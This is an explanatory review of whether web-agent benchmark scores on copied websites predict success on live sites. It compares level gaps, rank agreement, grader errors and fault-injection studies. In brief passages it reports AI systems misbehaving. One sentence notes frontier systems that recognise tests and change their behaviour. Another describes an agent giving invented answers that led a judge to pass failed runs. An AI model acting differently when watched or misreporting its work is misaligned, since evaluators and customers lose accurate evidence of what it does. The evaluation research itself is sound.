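# How well agent benchmark scores on mocked environments predict success on live websites and real tasks

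## What a benchmark score is asked to predict, and how the prediction can be tested

An AI agent is a language model combined with software, called a harness, that lets it act towards a goal. The agent clicks through a website, edits files, runs commands or writes to a customer, then uses the result to choose the next step. The harness shows the model the page or file, turns its output into clicks and keystrokes, records earlier steps and stops the run at a set limit. The same model in a new harness counts as a new agent. Researchers and companies score agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding which ones the agent has passed.

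Many of these benchmarks run in a mocked environment, a stand-in for the real setting such as a copied website, a virtual machine, a frozen code repository or a simulated customer. Readers of the scores mostly care about the live environment, meaning the actual website, codebase or customer. The live environment changes from day to day, and testers don't control it. How well mocked scores predict live results is an open question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and what agents do reliably on real tasks. The International AI Safety Report (2026) says that researchers still poorly understand the link between benchmark and real-world performance.

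### One task, from instruction to verdict

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates small working websites and tasks to carry out on them, and it includes the full draft of one task. The agent must book a venue called Grand Estate Gardens for a wedding in May 2026, with premium catering for 80 guests. The date must fall in one of the two cheaper price tiers and while the white roses are in peak bloom. The agent has to find the venue, read from a coloured calendar that the cheaper tiers begin on May 15, read from a separate chart that the roses peak from May 12 to 18, and work out that only May 15 to 18 meets both conditions. It then fills in the form and reports the confirmation code and the total price of $10,300, which is $3,500 for the venue plus $85 per guest for catering.

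The grader is whatever decides whether a task passed or failed. Here a language model compares the reported code and total with the stored answer. In tasks of this kind, the website computes the code from the agent's actions, so an agent cannot pass just by claiming success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly distinguishes a flight-booking agent's statement that it has booked a flight from the outcome, which is whether the database holds a reservation. Other benchmarks use unit tests or people as graders.

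The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent passes. It can vary between runs because the same agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs on one set of software repairs, in which the success rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. An average also doesn't show how consistently the agent succeeds. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, which matters to a business that puts the agent in front of customers.

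### Why testers build copies, and where a copy can differ

Testers can reset a copy of a website so that every agent faces the same pages, whereas on a real site, once one agent has booked May 16, the next finds the date taken. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of self-hosted sites, avoids live websites because CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep automated visitors out) and changing content would make comparisons unfair. *WebChoreArena* (2025) adds that product listings and review counts change too often for a stored answer to stay right. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that using real people as test customers is expensive and slow. A sandbox also prevents damage when an agent buys the wrong thing or deletes the wrong file. For some work, testers have little choice because privacy law keeps bank transactions and health records away from most of them, according to *Empowering Real-World*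 (2025), a survey of industrial agents.

The copy can depart from reality in its tasks, its environment, its user and its grader.

Testers need tasks with answers they can check, and this requirement affects which tasks end up in a benchmark. Yuan and colleagues generated 1,260 tasks and kept the 934 that a validating agent could complete within 50 browser actions. This filter removed 36% of the purchases and service bookings but only 11% of the look-ups. Many of the removed tasks were probably broken rather than hard, since the validating agent had the solution. Still, the remaining tasks include fewer transactions than the designers planned, and nobody filters real customers' requests this way.

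The environment is the most visible difference. Copied sites usually lack pop-ups, cookie dialogs and slow connections. WebForge includes these, but its sites have no server behind them and stock tens to hundreds of products, while a real shop has millions. Live scores can also mislead. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) mentions CAPTCHAs and pop-ups that stop all agents alike. When this happens, a low live score partly measures the barrier. The Singapore Consensus adds that some frontier systems can recognise a test and change their behaviour when they do. A crude copy is presumably easier to recognise.

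In customer service tests, a language model often plays the customer, and checking that this simulated user behaves like a person is not enough. *SimEval-IR* (2026) compares simulated users of search engines, two of which scored 0.910 and 0.919 on a measure of human-likeness. When each was used to test search systems, the rank correlation between its ranking and the reference ranking was 0.82 for one and 0.07 for the other.

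A mocked score can be too high or too low, because a grader can pass inadequate work (a false pass) or fail adequate work (a false fail). False fails can lower a score substantially. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found faults, including that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the faults were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

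### Levels, order and trend

A hotel chain that wants to let an agent handle bookings without supervision needs to know how often it will succeed. The relevant measure is the level gap, the difference in percentage points between the mocked and live success rates. An engineer choosing between agents can accept a large level gap as long as there is rank agreement, meaning that the agent that scores better on the benchmark also performs better in use. Forecasters and regulators mostly follow the trend, and ask whether a ten-point gain on the benchmark comes with a similar gain in real use, or with any gain at all.

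These can come apart. Suppose that testers run three agents on shopping and on travel booking, each time with the same tasks on copied sites and on real ones, and get the following success rates (the numbers are invented):

| Agent | Copied shops | Real shops | Copied travel sites | Real travel sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 44% | 66% | 45% |
| B | 60% | 32% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 54% | 57% |

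In shopping, scores on the copies are poor predictors of the level of success on the real shops. Agent A completes 80% of orders on the copies but only 44% on the real shops, a level gap of 36 points. The copied scores still rank the agents correctly, so a buyer who relies on them picks the right agent. The spacing is also proportional, with every 20 points on the copies corresponding to 12 on the real shops. With enough measurements of this kind, one could correct the level by multiplying the copied score by 0.6 and subtracting 4.

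In travel, the averages are close, at 60% on the copies and 54% on the real sites, but the ranking changes. Agent A scores highest on the copies and lowest on the real sites, 15 points behind B, perhaps because its harness relies on a page layout that only the copies have. Correcting the scores doesn't help, because any formula that predicts a higher live score from a higher copy score would still rank A first.

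The shopping figures illustrate a trend if they are treated as three successive releases of one product, with C first and A last. Scores then rise 40 points on the copies and 24 points on the real shops. Even a trend that has held for years can break. If developers train their models towards a popular benchmark, its scores may rise faster than usefulness does. Conversely, Anthropic warns that when scores are near the maximum, large gains in ability appear as small gains in score. It cites the code-review company Qodo, which at first saw little improvement in Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-attempt coding tests missed the gains on longer tasks.

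### Changing one thing at a time

The difference between an agent's published scores on a benchmark of copied sites and a different benchmark of live sites doesn't measure the effect of realism, because the two benchmarks pose different tasks and probably have different graders and step limits. Suppose an agent scores 70% on the copied sites and 40% on the live ones. If it would score only 50% on the live benchmark's tasks when they were moved onto copies, then 20 of the 30 points come from harder tasks and 10 from the live web, but a reader couldn't work out that split from the published scores alone.

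The same doubt applies to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which sorts safety tests by realism, from recorded logs through imitated tools and isolated containers up to live systems. Unsafe behaviour is more common in the more realistic tests, and the paper attributes this to realism. That may well be right, but tests at different levels of realism also contain different tasks, even where they address similar risks. If the tasks in the more realistic tests were more tempting, that would produce the same pattern.

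A paired comparison avoids this by keeping the agent and tasks the same and changing only the site, the user or the grader. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a program between the agent and the website that could delay pages or replace them with error messages. They ran an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 660 WebArena tasks. The agent passed 12.4% of the tasks when the program introduced no faults, 3.7% with network errors and 5.3% with server errors. Only the faults differed between runs, so they caused the drop. The average run fell from 12.6 steps to about 3 because the agent tended to declare the task impossible instead of reloading the page, as a person would have.

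Adding an instruction to refresh the page brought the score under network errors back up to 7.1%. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, the same instruction raised the score from 2% to 41%, compared with 42% without faults. Much of the model's apparent weakness came from the lack of this instruction in the harness, which is why the harness has to stay fixed in such a comparison. The experiment measures how much damage a fault does when it occurs, not how often real websites fail. Newer models may well reload the page without being told to.

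Robotics has taken paired tests further, since a laboratory can run the same policy (the trained program that steers the robot) on a real table and on a simulated one. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, using a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER. They wanted the simulator to rank policies correctly, even if its success rates differed from the real ones, and they report two measures of this. Pearson's correlation, r, is 1 when real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, but a little noise can change it widely among policies of similar quality. So they added the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which weights each ordering mistake by the difference in real success rate. It takes the largest such difference between each policy and any other that the simulator ranks wrongly against it, then averages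 these figures over all policies. The invented shopping scores give an r of 1 and an MMRV of 0, even though the simulated and real success rates differ. The travel scores give an r of −0.76 and an MMRV of 0.14, the average of 15 points for A, 15 for B and 12 for C. For six real policies, SIMPLER reached an average r of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056.

That agreement did not carry over to newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) re-tested SIMPLER with five of them, under disturbances such as changed lighting and rearranged objects, and found an average r of 0.402 and an MMRV of 0.128. These figures are rough because each policy had only five real attempts per task and type of disturbance. Part of the fall may also come from the choice of policies. The six in the original study included three snapshots of one policy at different stages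 of training, one from the very start, and almost any sensible test will rank a barely trained robot below a trained one. A high correlation is similarly easy to get on a leaderboard that mixes old, weak agents with new, strong ones, so it is little evidence that the benchmark ranks the top two correctly. Weak agreement also limits how much simulation can add to real tests. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a method that adds many simulated runs to a few real ones. Where simulated results predicted real ones poorly, the extra runs did not make the estimate of real performance more precise.

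Pairing results by task does not make up for a very small sample. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example that compares two configurations on five tasks, with three repeats each. Combining the repeats into one score per task leaves five pairs, and the test statistic of 2.41 is below the 2.776 needed to establish that one configuration is better.

### What a controlled test and a live test can each support

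Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that live tests are not simply better than tests on copies, because a score supports no definite comparison until the tester has declared what the candidate is and which conditions stay fixed. If two models score 62 and 58 in the same harness and environment, the difference is evidence about the models under that setup. If each developer used its own harness, the scores compare whole systems, and the harness may account for the difference. A tester who instead keeps one agent and varies the conditions, for example by moving from a frozen copy of the web to the live one, learns about the agent's robustness.

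Zhu and colleagues compare sandbox testing to a wind tunnel. Matched airflow lets engineers compare two wings meaningfully, but the results guarantee nothing about untested conditions. Zhu and colleagues answer the objection that a sandbox leaves out what matters in deployment by saying that controlled and live tests provide complementary evidence. This seems right as far as it goes. When an agent gives a wrong answer on the live web, the cause may be the model or a search engine that returned different results that day, and distinguishing the two requires a controlled run.

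A carefully conditional claim about a copied site still gives the hotel chain no forecast for the real one. Zhu and colleagues propose that when a benchmark changes version, its maintainers run the same anchor agents on both versions, with paired tasks where possible, and report how far scores shift and which ranks reverse. Every mocked benchmark needs a similar study comparing the copied site with the real one. WebForge doesn't have one. Yuan and colleagues leave out a formal correlation study and instead point to another browser benchmark with the same order at the top: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then GPT-5, although they had tested GPT-5.2. Three agents would match a given order by chance one time in six.

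## Copied websites against real ones: WebArena and WebChoreArena

The closest thing to such a study is a small experiment in an appendix to *WebChoreArena*, which was developed at the University of Tokyo. The experiment tested three models on 70 chores on real websites and compared their success rates with those from copied sites. The copied sites came from WebArena, which had become the usual test for web agents, so the comparison depends partly on what WebArena's sites and tasks are like.

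### The copies and their tasks

*WebArena* describes how its developers, at Carnegie Mellon University, chose which sites to copy by going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. They settled on a shop, a discussion forum like Reddit, a GitLab site where programmers store and discuss code, and the administration pages of an online store. They built these from open-source software, filled them with data from real sites, and added a map, an English Wikipedia and tools such as a calculator. The GitLab copy is closer to the original than the shop is, because it runs on GitLab's own code, while the shop is a generic store called OneStopShop.

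WebArena has 812 tasks, which its developers made by filling in 241 templates. Some tasks ask for a fact, such as when the user last bought shampoo. Others ask the agent to find a page or change something, such as by asking on a forum whether one needs a car in New York. For that task, the grader opens the newest post and checks that it is in the New York forum and contains the words "a car in NYC". For questions of fact, it compares the agent's answer with a stored one, sometimes using a language model that accepts different wordings. A few tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the agent passes these by saying they can't be done.

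In 2023 the best agent, built on GPT-4, passed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks, while five computer science students passed 78.24% of a sample. The agent's score fell to 11.70% when its prompt told it to stop if a task seemed impossible, and it wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible.

By 2025 WebArena no longer separated the strongest models well, partly because about a fifth of its tasks had faulty instructions or grading. WebChoreArena uses the same four sites for 532 new, more laborious tasks. For example, an agent may have to add up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum, or read pricing rules on one page and apply them to an order on another. The developers tested early task ideas on an agent built on Claude to find out where it failed. Eight students scored only 50.2%, mostly because they overlooked an instruction or miscounted.

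GPT-4o reached 42.8% on WebArena but no more than 6.8% on WebChoreArena. Both benchmarks run on the same copied sites, so the realism of the sites can't explain this 36-point drop. Agents usually found the right pages but had trouble completing the tasks afterwards. In the copied shop, GPT-4o reached the necessary page in 81.1% of tasks where the developers checked for this, but it completed only 4.3% of the shop's tasks in the same harness.

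### Seventy chores on real websites

*WebChoreArena* reports the following success rates. The number of chores passed, the level gap and the share of the score kept follow from them.

| Model | Copied sites (532 tasks) | Real sites (70 tasks) | Chores passed on real sites | Level gap | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | 4 | −2.3 points | 168% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | 17 | 12.5 points | 66% |
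| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | 22 | 16.9 points | 65% |

The three models ranked in the same order on the copies and the real sites. The two stronger models scored about two-thirds as high on the real sites as on the copies. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the real sites, but four passes are too few to conclude much from.

With only 70 chores, chance has a large effect on all the live scores. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 5.5 points for GPT-5, 5.1 for Gemini and 2.8 for GPT-4o. The scores on the copies have standard errors of about 2 points or less. GPT-5 scored 16.9 points lower on the live sites than on the copies, give or take about 12 points at 95% confidence, and Gemini scored 12.5 points lower, give or take about 11. Both models therefore probably did worse on the real chores, but they could have kept anywhere from roughly 40% to 90%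 of their scores on the copies. These ranges are slightly too narrow, because the formula treats every task as independent and the 532 tasks come from only 117 templates.

The order of GPT-5 and Gemini is also uncertain. GPT-5 beat Gemini by five chores on the real sites. The evidence for GPT-5 would be strongest if it passed every chore that Gemini passed and five more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same model one time in 16. The experiment does establish that GPT-4o, in a version from May 2024, was well behind two models from 2025.

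Even on copied websites, the ranking of two closely matched models can depend on the harness. In the BrowserGym harness, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 37.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8%. In AgentOccam, Gemini scored 36.5% and Claude 31.1%. A buyer choosing between the two would have needed to know which harness the product used.

### What else could explain the gap

The comparison is not paired, because the 70 real chores are different tasks on different sites and may be harder or easier than the original 532. On the copies, GPT-5's score ranged from 35.4% on tasks that span several sites to 61.4% on the store's administration pages. That spread is wider than the gap between its scores on the copies and on the real sites, so a different mix of chores could produce a gap of this size or hide a larger one. A human score on the 70 real chores would have helped to show whether they are harder or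 easier.

The developers also gave the agents written tips for each copied site, such as where to find past orders and how to add a product. People who send an agent to an unfamiliar site don't usually supply such tips, so scores on the copies somewhat overstate how well the agents would do in ordinary use.

Real sites changed so often that the developers had trouble verifying the results. A grader with a day-old comment count may reject a correct answer, and such errors would lower only the live scores. Many sites also blocked the agents. *WebChoreArena* doesn't report how many chores were blocked, but a rough calculation shows that blocking alone could explain the live scores. If sites had blocked 24 of the 70 chores and the models had done as well on the other 46 as on the copies, GPT-5 would have passed 22 and Gemini 17, which are the numbers observed. The models' skill would then have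 carried over to the real sites in full, though a customer would still have found the blocked chores undone. A blocking rate of one-third is plausible, since *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that bot detection stopped about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live sites.

### Adding one real-world feature at a time

Paired comparisons that disturb only the site can show what causes a drop. Kara and colleagues, whose program injects faults between agent and website, ran it on two benchmarks besides WebArena. REAL consists of replicas of popular sites such as Amazon and Uber, and WebVoyager of tasks on 15 live sites. The agents, all built on GPT-4o, had these success rates:

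| Benchmark | No fault | Network errors | Server errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (copied sites) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| REAL (copied sites) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 42% | 2% | 30% |

Server errors lowered scores much less on WebVoyager because its harness sends the agent to Google when a page fails, and the agent can carry on from there. Telling the agent to refresh the page restored the WebVoyager scores almost completely but had little effect on REAL, where the score under network errors went from 4.5% to 3.6%, a difference of one task.

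Slow-loading scripts, by contrast, hurt the agents on the copies but made almost no difference on the live sites. Kara and colleagues explain that a real page loads so many scripts that delaying five hardly matters, whereas the same delay can disable a copy that has only a few. The live-site agent also used browser-control software that tolerated longer delays. Adding faults to a copy to make it more realistic can therefore make it harder than the real site.

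Harmless pop-ups with a close button caused few problems. For a tougher test, Kara and colleagues added a pop-up to REAL that offered free bitcoin and had a large green button leading to an unrelated site. They counted clicks on the button rather than completed tasks. GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of 112 tasks, and two open models clicked it in 110 and 97. Some agents then continued the original task on the wrong site, including one that typed "laptop" into the site's search bar.

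More recent models also lose ground when the site misbehaves. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, ran eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks across ten generated websites. They tested each model on clean sites and then with one kind of disturbance at a time. Their measure is the share of checkpoints an agent passes, which gives credit for part of a task. Averaged over the eight models, it was as follows:

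| Condition | Checkpoints passed | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sites | 53.9% | |
| Redundant and misleading page code | 49.9% | 4.0 points |
| Actions that fail at random, 35% of the time | 46.2% | 7.7 points |
| Resized, rotated or shifted page elements | 45.8% | 8.1 points |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 10.9 points |
| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | 31.3% | 22.6 points |
| Some buttons need a double click, without a notice | 26.2% | 27.7 points |

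Human testers passed every checkpoint in every condition. Requiring a double click caused the largest drops, but it is the least realistic change because few websites require one. The drop with pop-ups is a better guide to performance on ordinary websites, though part of it may come from the limit of 100 steps per run. GPT-5.2 averaged 66 steps on the clean sites and 78 with pop-ups, which left it fewer steps to finish the task.

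The models ranked in mostly the same order with pop-ups as without them. The top three stayed the same, GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to sixth, and the rank correlation between the clean and pop-up scores is 0.90. This is better evidence for rank agreement than the 70 real chores, because it covers eight models on identical tasks. However, it covers only one kind of disturbance, and the sites are still generated.

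Companies also redesign their sites. To study this, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, built six versions each of an encyclopaedia, a news site and a shop, most of them modelled on successive eras of web design. They kept the 231 tasks and the underlying data the same. Some early versions have the search box at the bottom of the page, while modern ones may have pop-up advertisements and an icon in place of a search button. Agents that work from screenshots were vulnerable to these changes. Agents that read the page as text became brittle after being trained on a single version.

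That second result matters for any benchmark that developers also use for training, because an agent can learn the layout of one copied shop and score well there without getting better at shopping. Training on successful runs from several versions raised the success rate of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, from 20.4% to 37.7%. However, most of the versions imitate older designs, and models have probably seen more modern pages than old ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much future redesigns will lower an agent's success rate.

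None of these experiments measures how often such problems occur on real sites, so we can only roughly check their effect against the 70 chores. If one WebArena task in 20 ran into network errors like those Kara and colleagues injected, the agent's average score would fall from 12.4% to about 12.0%. Such errors would have to affect about half of all tasks to explain the loss of a third of the score on the real chores. Ordinary technical faults are therefore unlikely to account for most of that gap, unless real sites are far less reliable than most people find them.

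### A live track and a copied track without matched results

*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) contains 870 data-analysis tasks on 29 websites, including government statistics portals and a music database. It has a live track and a containerised track, which preserves copies of some of the sites. The paper reports agents' scores only for the live track, so there are no matched results for the copies. The best agent, the Browser Use harness with GPT-5.1, passed 22.2% of the tasks. People with data-science experience passed about 90% on the live sites, which were identical to the copies at the time.

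In Hsu and colleagues' comparison of WebDS with other benchmarks, AgentOccam with GPT-4o scored 45.7% on WebArena and 4.8% on WebDS. They attribute the fall to the demands of data analysis. The e-commerce and forum results support this, because WebDS reuses WebArena's copied shop and forum with new tasks, and AgentOccam scored even lower in that group, at 2.2%. Both here and in GPT-4o's fall from WebArena to WebChoreArena, harder tasks lowered the score far more than the change from copied to real sites appears to have done in the 70-chore experiment.

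### The case for reproducible copies

*WebChoreArena* says that general navigation needs testing on real sites, but it uses copies for its own chores because the content of real sites keeps changing. If two teams test a month apart and the second gets a higher score, the agent may have improved or the site may have become easier. The problem grows with time. *WebHarbor* found that 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were out of date because the sites had changed, and Yuan and colleagues cite a finding that nearly half the tasks in an older collection, Mind2Web, expired within two years.

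Testers can also set tasks on copied sites that they can't easily set on real ones. WebHarbor is a set of 153 copied sites with 3,518 tasks, of which 31.8% require the agent to log in and 35.6% change stored data, for instance by making a booking. Benchmarks on live sites rarely include tasks behind a login, although people spend much of their time online using accounts. A good copy may therefore predict success at these tasks better than a live test limited to looking things up.

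The quality of the copies matters, and coding agents don't reliably build good ones on their own. In a pilot of 26 sites for WebHarbor, 13 had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. Human reviewers then checked every site over two or three rounds. The finished copies still contain only the pages and data that the tasks need and some plausible wrong choices, so an agent has fewer ways to get lost than on the real Amazon.

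Copied websites can also break or be inaccessible to some agents. Searches on WebArena's map stopped returning results in April 2025, and *WebChoreArena* re-examined the benchmark without the map, which left 684 of the 812 tasks. *WebChoreArena* also tried to test Operator, OpenAI's commercial web agent, but the agent couldn't establish a secure connection to the WebArena sandbox. It therefore has no score on this benchmark, even though customers could use it on real websites.

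The defenders of copied sites have less evidence that scores on them predict live results. Yuan and colleagues say WebForge ranks models in broadly the same order as other browser benchmarks, but they did no formal correlation study, so the claim rests mainly on the three-model match already described. They add that removing screenshots lowered scores on WebForge, as it did on VisualWebArena, but VisualWebArena also runs on self-hosted sites, so this only shows that two sets of copies agree. They acknowledge that their static sites can't reproduce prices that change by the second or several people editing the same document.

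Training provides some indirect evidence. WebHarbor's developers trained a small model of about four billion parameters on their copies, rewarding it for success. *WebHarbor* reports that it then performed competitively with leading open-source agents on live-web benchmarks. Some of what an agent learns on copies evidently carries over to real sites, but this doesn't show that the agent with the higher score on the copies will also do better on the real sites. WebHarbor could be used to test that, because its copies include all 15 of WebVoyager's websites and its developers began with WebVoyager's 643 tasks. A tester could drop the expired tasks and give several agents the rest on both the copies and the live sites in the same week.

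## When a benchmark on live sites also misleads: WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web

That test would show how closely the copies match live WebVoyager, but a live benchmark can also be a poor guide to everyday use. WebVoyager's 15 sites include Amazon, GitHub and Booking.com. When the benchmark came out in 2024, its developers' agent passed 57% of the tasks. About a year later, several companies reported scores between 80% and 90%, and web agents looked almost ready for general use.

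Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested that impression by running six agents on Online-Mind2Web, their new set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator passed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 passed 56.3%. The other four were SeeAct at 30.7%, Browser Use at 30.0%, Claude Computer Use 3.5 at 29.0% and Agent-E at 28.0%. Only eight tasks separate these four, so their order could be chance. But SeeAct is a simple agent from early 2024, and the three newer agents showed no improvement over it.

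For three of the agents, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, list the WebVoyager scores that the developers had reported:

| Agent | WebVoyager, as reported | Online-Mind2Web, human-judged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% | 59 points |
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% | 26 points |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | 45 points |

The agents' ranking changed as well as their scores. Browser Use was two points ahead of Operator on WebVoyager but 31 points behind it on Online-Mind2Web. A company choosing between them by WebVoyager score would have picked the agent that completed half as many Online-Mind2Web tasks. The test setup may explain part of the 31-point gap. To limit costs, Xue and colleagues stopped SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E after 25 steps, while Operator's runs often exceeded 100 screenshots.

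These scores are out of date, since the best agents have now passed more than 97% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, but the causes of the gap can still affect any live benchmark.

### Tasks that a search engine can answer

Xue and colleagues built a deliberately naive agent that searched Google, opened one of the links and looked for the answer there, without using the site any further. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks and 22% of 100 sampled Online-Mind2Web tasks. Akkil and colleagues found that about 15% of WebVoyager's tasks make little use of a web agent's abilities. The answers to many of these are well-known facts, such as the release date of *Guardians of the Galaxy Vol. 3*, which a model may know from its training.

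Such shortcuts inflate the score, but they can't explain most of the fall. Suppose Browser Use passed every task that the search agent could solve, which is 51 in every 100. To reach 89%, it must also have passed 38 of the other 49, or 78%. Dropping the searchable tasks would therefore have lowered its score by about 11 points, far less than the 59-point fall.

The other tasks could still be easy in different ways. Xue and colleagues rated their own tasks as easy if a person needs up to five steps, medium for six to ten and hard for eleven or more. The six agents' average success rate fell by 31.6 points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard. Claude Computer Use 3.7 passed 90.4% of the easy tasks but only 32.4% of the hard ones, according to the leaderboard tracker Steel.dev.

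Operator passed 83.1% of the easy tasks in Online-Mind2Web, close to its 87% on WebVoyager, so harder tasks might account for most of the drop in its overall score. Browser Use passed only 55.4% of the easy tasks, and difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why that is so far below its 89% on WebVoyager.

### Fifteen websites or 136

An average over 15 websites depends heavily on which 15 they are. In Akkil and colleagues' revised version of WebVoyager, Operator passed every task on Apple's site and 35% of those on Booking.com. Each of the two sites supplied 35 of the 535 tasks, so replacing Apple's site with one as hard as Booking.com would lower Operator's overall score by about four points. Developers can also tune an agent to 15 sites more easily than to the 136 in Online-Mind2Web.

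WebVoyager's tasks are also less varied. A language model generated many of them from examples, while most of Online-Mind2Web's tasks are based on requests that people wrote. Xue and colleagues didn't test coverage separately from difficulty, so we don't know how much of the gap coverage explains.

### A judging model that reads the agent's own answer

WebVoyager's grader is a language model that receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. The answer can be false, as when Browser Use was asked to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and gave a list that included one car in Wisconsin and one in California. In another run, it called a job the most recent without having sorted the listings by date. Xue and colleagues found that invented answers like these often led the grader to pass failed runs.

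With GPT-4o, this judge agreed with people on 73.9% of verdicts, averaged over five agents. WebVoyager had reported 85.3% in 2024, according to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Longer runs are one likely reason for the drop. Agreement fell as Operator took more steps, because the judge had to process too many screenshots at once. A judge that has worked well may therefore need to be checked again on newer agents.

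Rosset and colleagues measured the judge's effect directly by grading the same runs twice. Their own judging system, the Universal Verifier, checks each requirement of a task against the screenshots most relevant to it. They applied it to runs by GPT-5 and by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model:

| Agent and judge | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, each benchmark's own judge | 90.6% | 62.0% | 28.6 points |
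| GPT-5, Universal Verifier | 71.0% | 48.6% | 22.4 points |
| Fara-7B, each benchmark's own judge | 74.6% | 32.2% | 42.4 points |
| Fara-7B, Universal Verifier | 37.9% | 15.8% | 22.1 points |

On WebVoyager, changing only the judge lowered GPT-5's score by 19.6 points and Fara-7B's by 36.7. With the same judge on both benchmarks, each agent scored about 22 points lower on Online-Mind2Web, presumably because it has harder tasks and a wider range of sites. The choice of judge therefore mattered about as much as the choice of tasks for GPT-5, and more for Fara-7B. When an agent fails more often, a lenient judge has more failures it can wrongly count as successes, which may also be why Browser Use's score fell further than Operator's.

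The Universal Verifier has the opposite fault. It failed about a third of the runs that human labellers passed. The true success rates probably lie between the two judges' figures.

### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Human judging is slow and expensive, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic grader, WebJudge. A language model first lists the key points that the task states, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those that score at least 3. Finally, it decides whether the agent succeeded, using the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions. WebJudge never receives the agent's final answer. The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State team that maintains the benchmark, also tells leaderboard entrants to leave it out.

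Using OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of verdicts, and its success rates differed from the human ones by an average of 3.8 points. The difference in success rates is smaller than the rate of disagreement because false passes and false fails partly cancel out. For Operator, WebJudge disagreed with people on about 49 of the 300 runs. The published rates imply that about 20 of these were false passes and 29 were false fails, so Operator's score was only three points too low.

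Some of the false fails probably come from WebJudge's strict instructions. If a task asks for items from $25 to $200 and the agent sets the filter to $0 to $200, the run fails. Typing all the requirements into a search box instead of using the site's filters can also count as failure. Graders that follow fixed rules can also be too strict, and *AgentRewardBench* (2025) reports that they tend to understate web agents' success.

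WebJudge did worse on some later agents. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025), from a company that develops web agents, gives results from both WebJudge and human evaluators at a firm called Halluminate. Steel.dev lists these pairs:

| Agent | Human judges | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator n1 | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

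WebJudge's scores were 12 to 14 points too low for three of the agents and about 4 points too high for Claude 4.5, which rose from last place to second. Four agents are a small sample, but errors this large could reverse a purchasing decision.

### WebVoyager under one set of rules

Akkil and colleagues compared published WebVoyager results and found that companies had run the benchmark under their own rules. Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult. Counting all 55 as failures would lower the score from 89% to 81%. The developers also checked by hand the runs that their judge had failed or was unsure about, but not the ones it had passed, which could correct false fails but left every false pass in the score.

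Skyvern, another company, made some tasks easier. For example, it changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which saves the agent from searching through several pages of results. The tester's location can also matter, because the sports site ESPN shows different menus in different countries and European visitors may face cookie banners.

Akkil and colleagues reviewed all 643 tasks and produced a standard version with 535. Each task names the website the agent must use, and a script sets any dates a fixed number of days ahead. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA, and the agent gets another attempt only after an external problem such as a site outage. Written criteria for each task helped two reviewers agree on 95.9% of verdicts.

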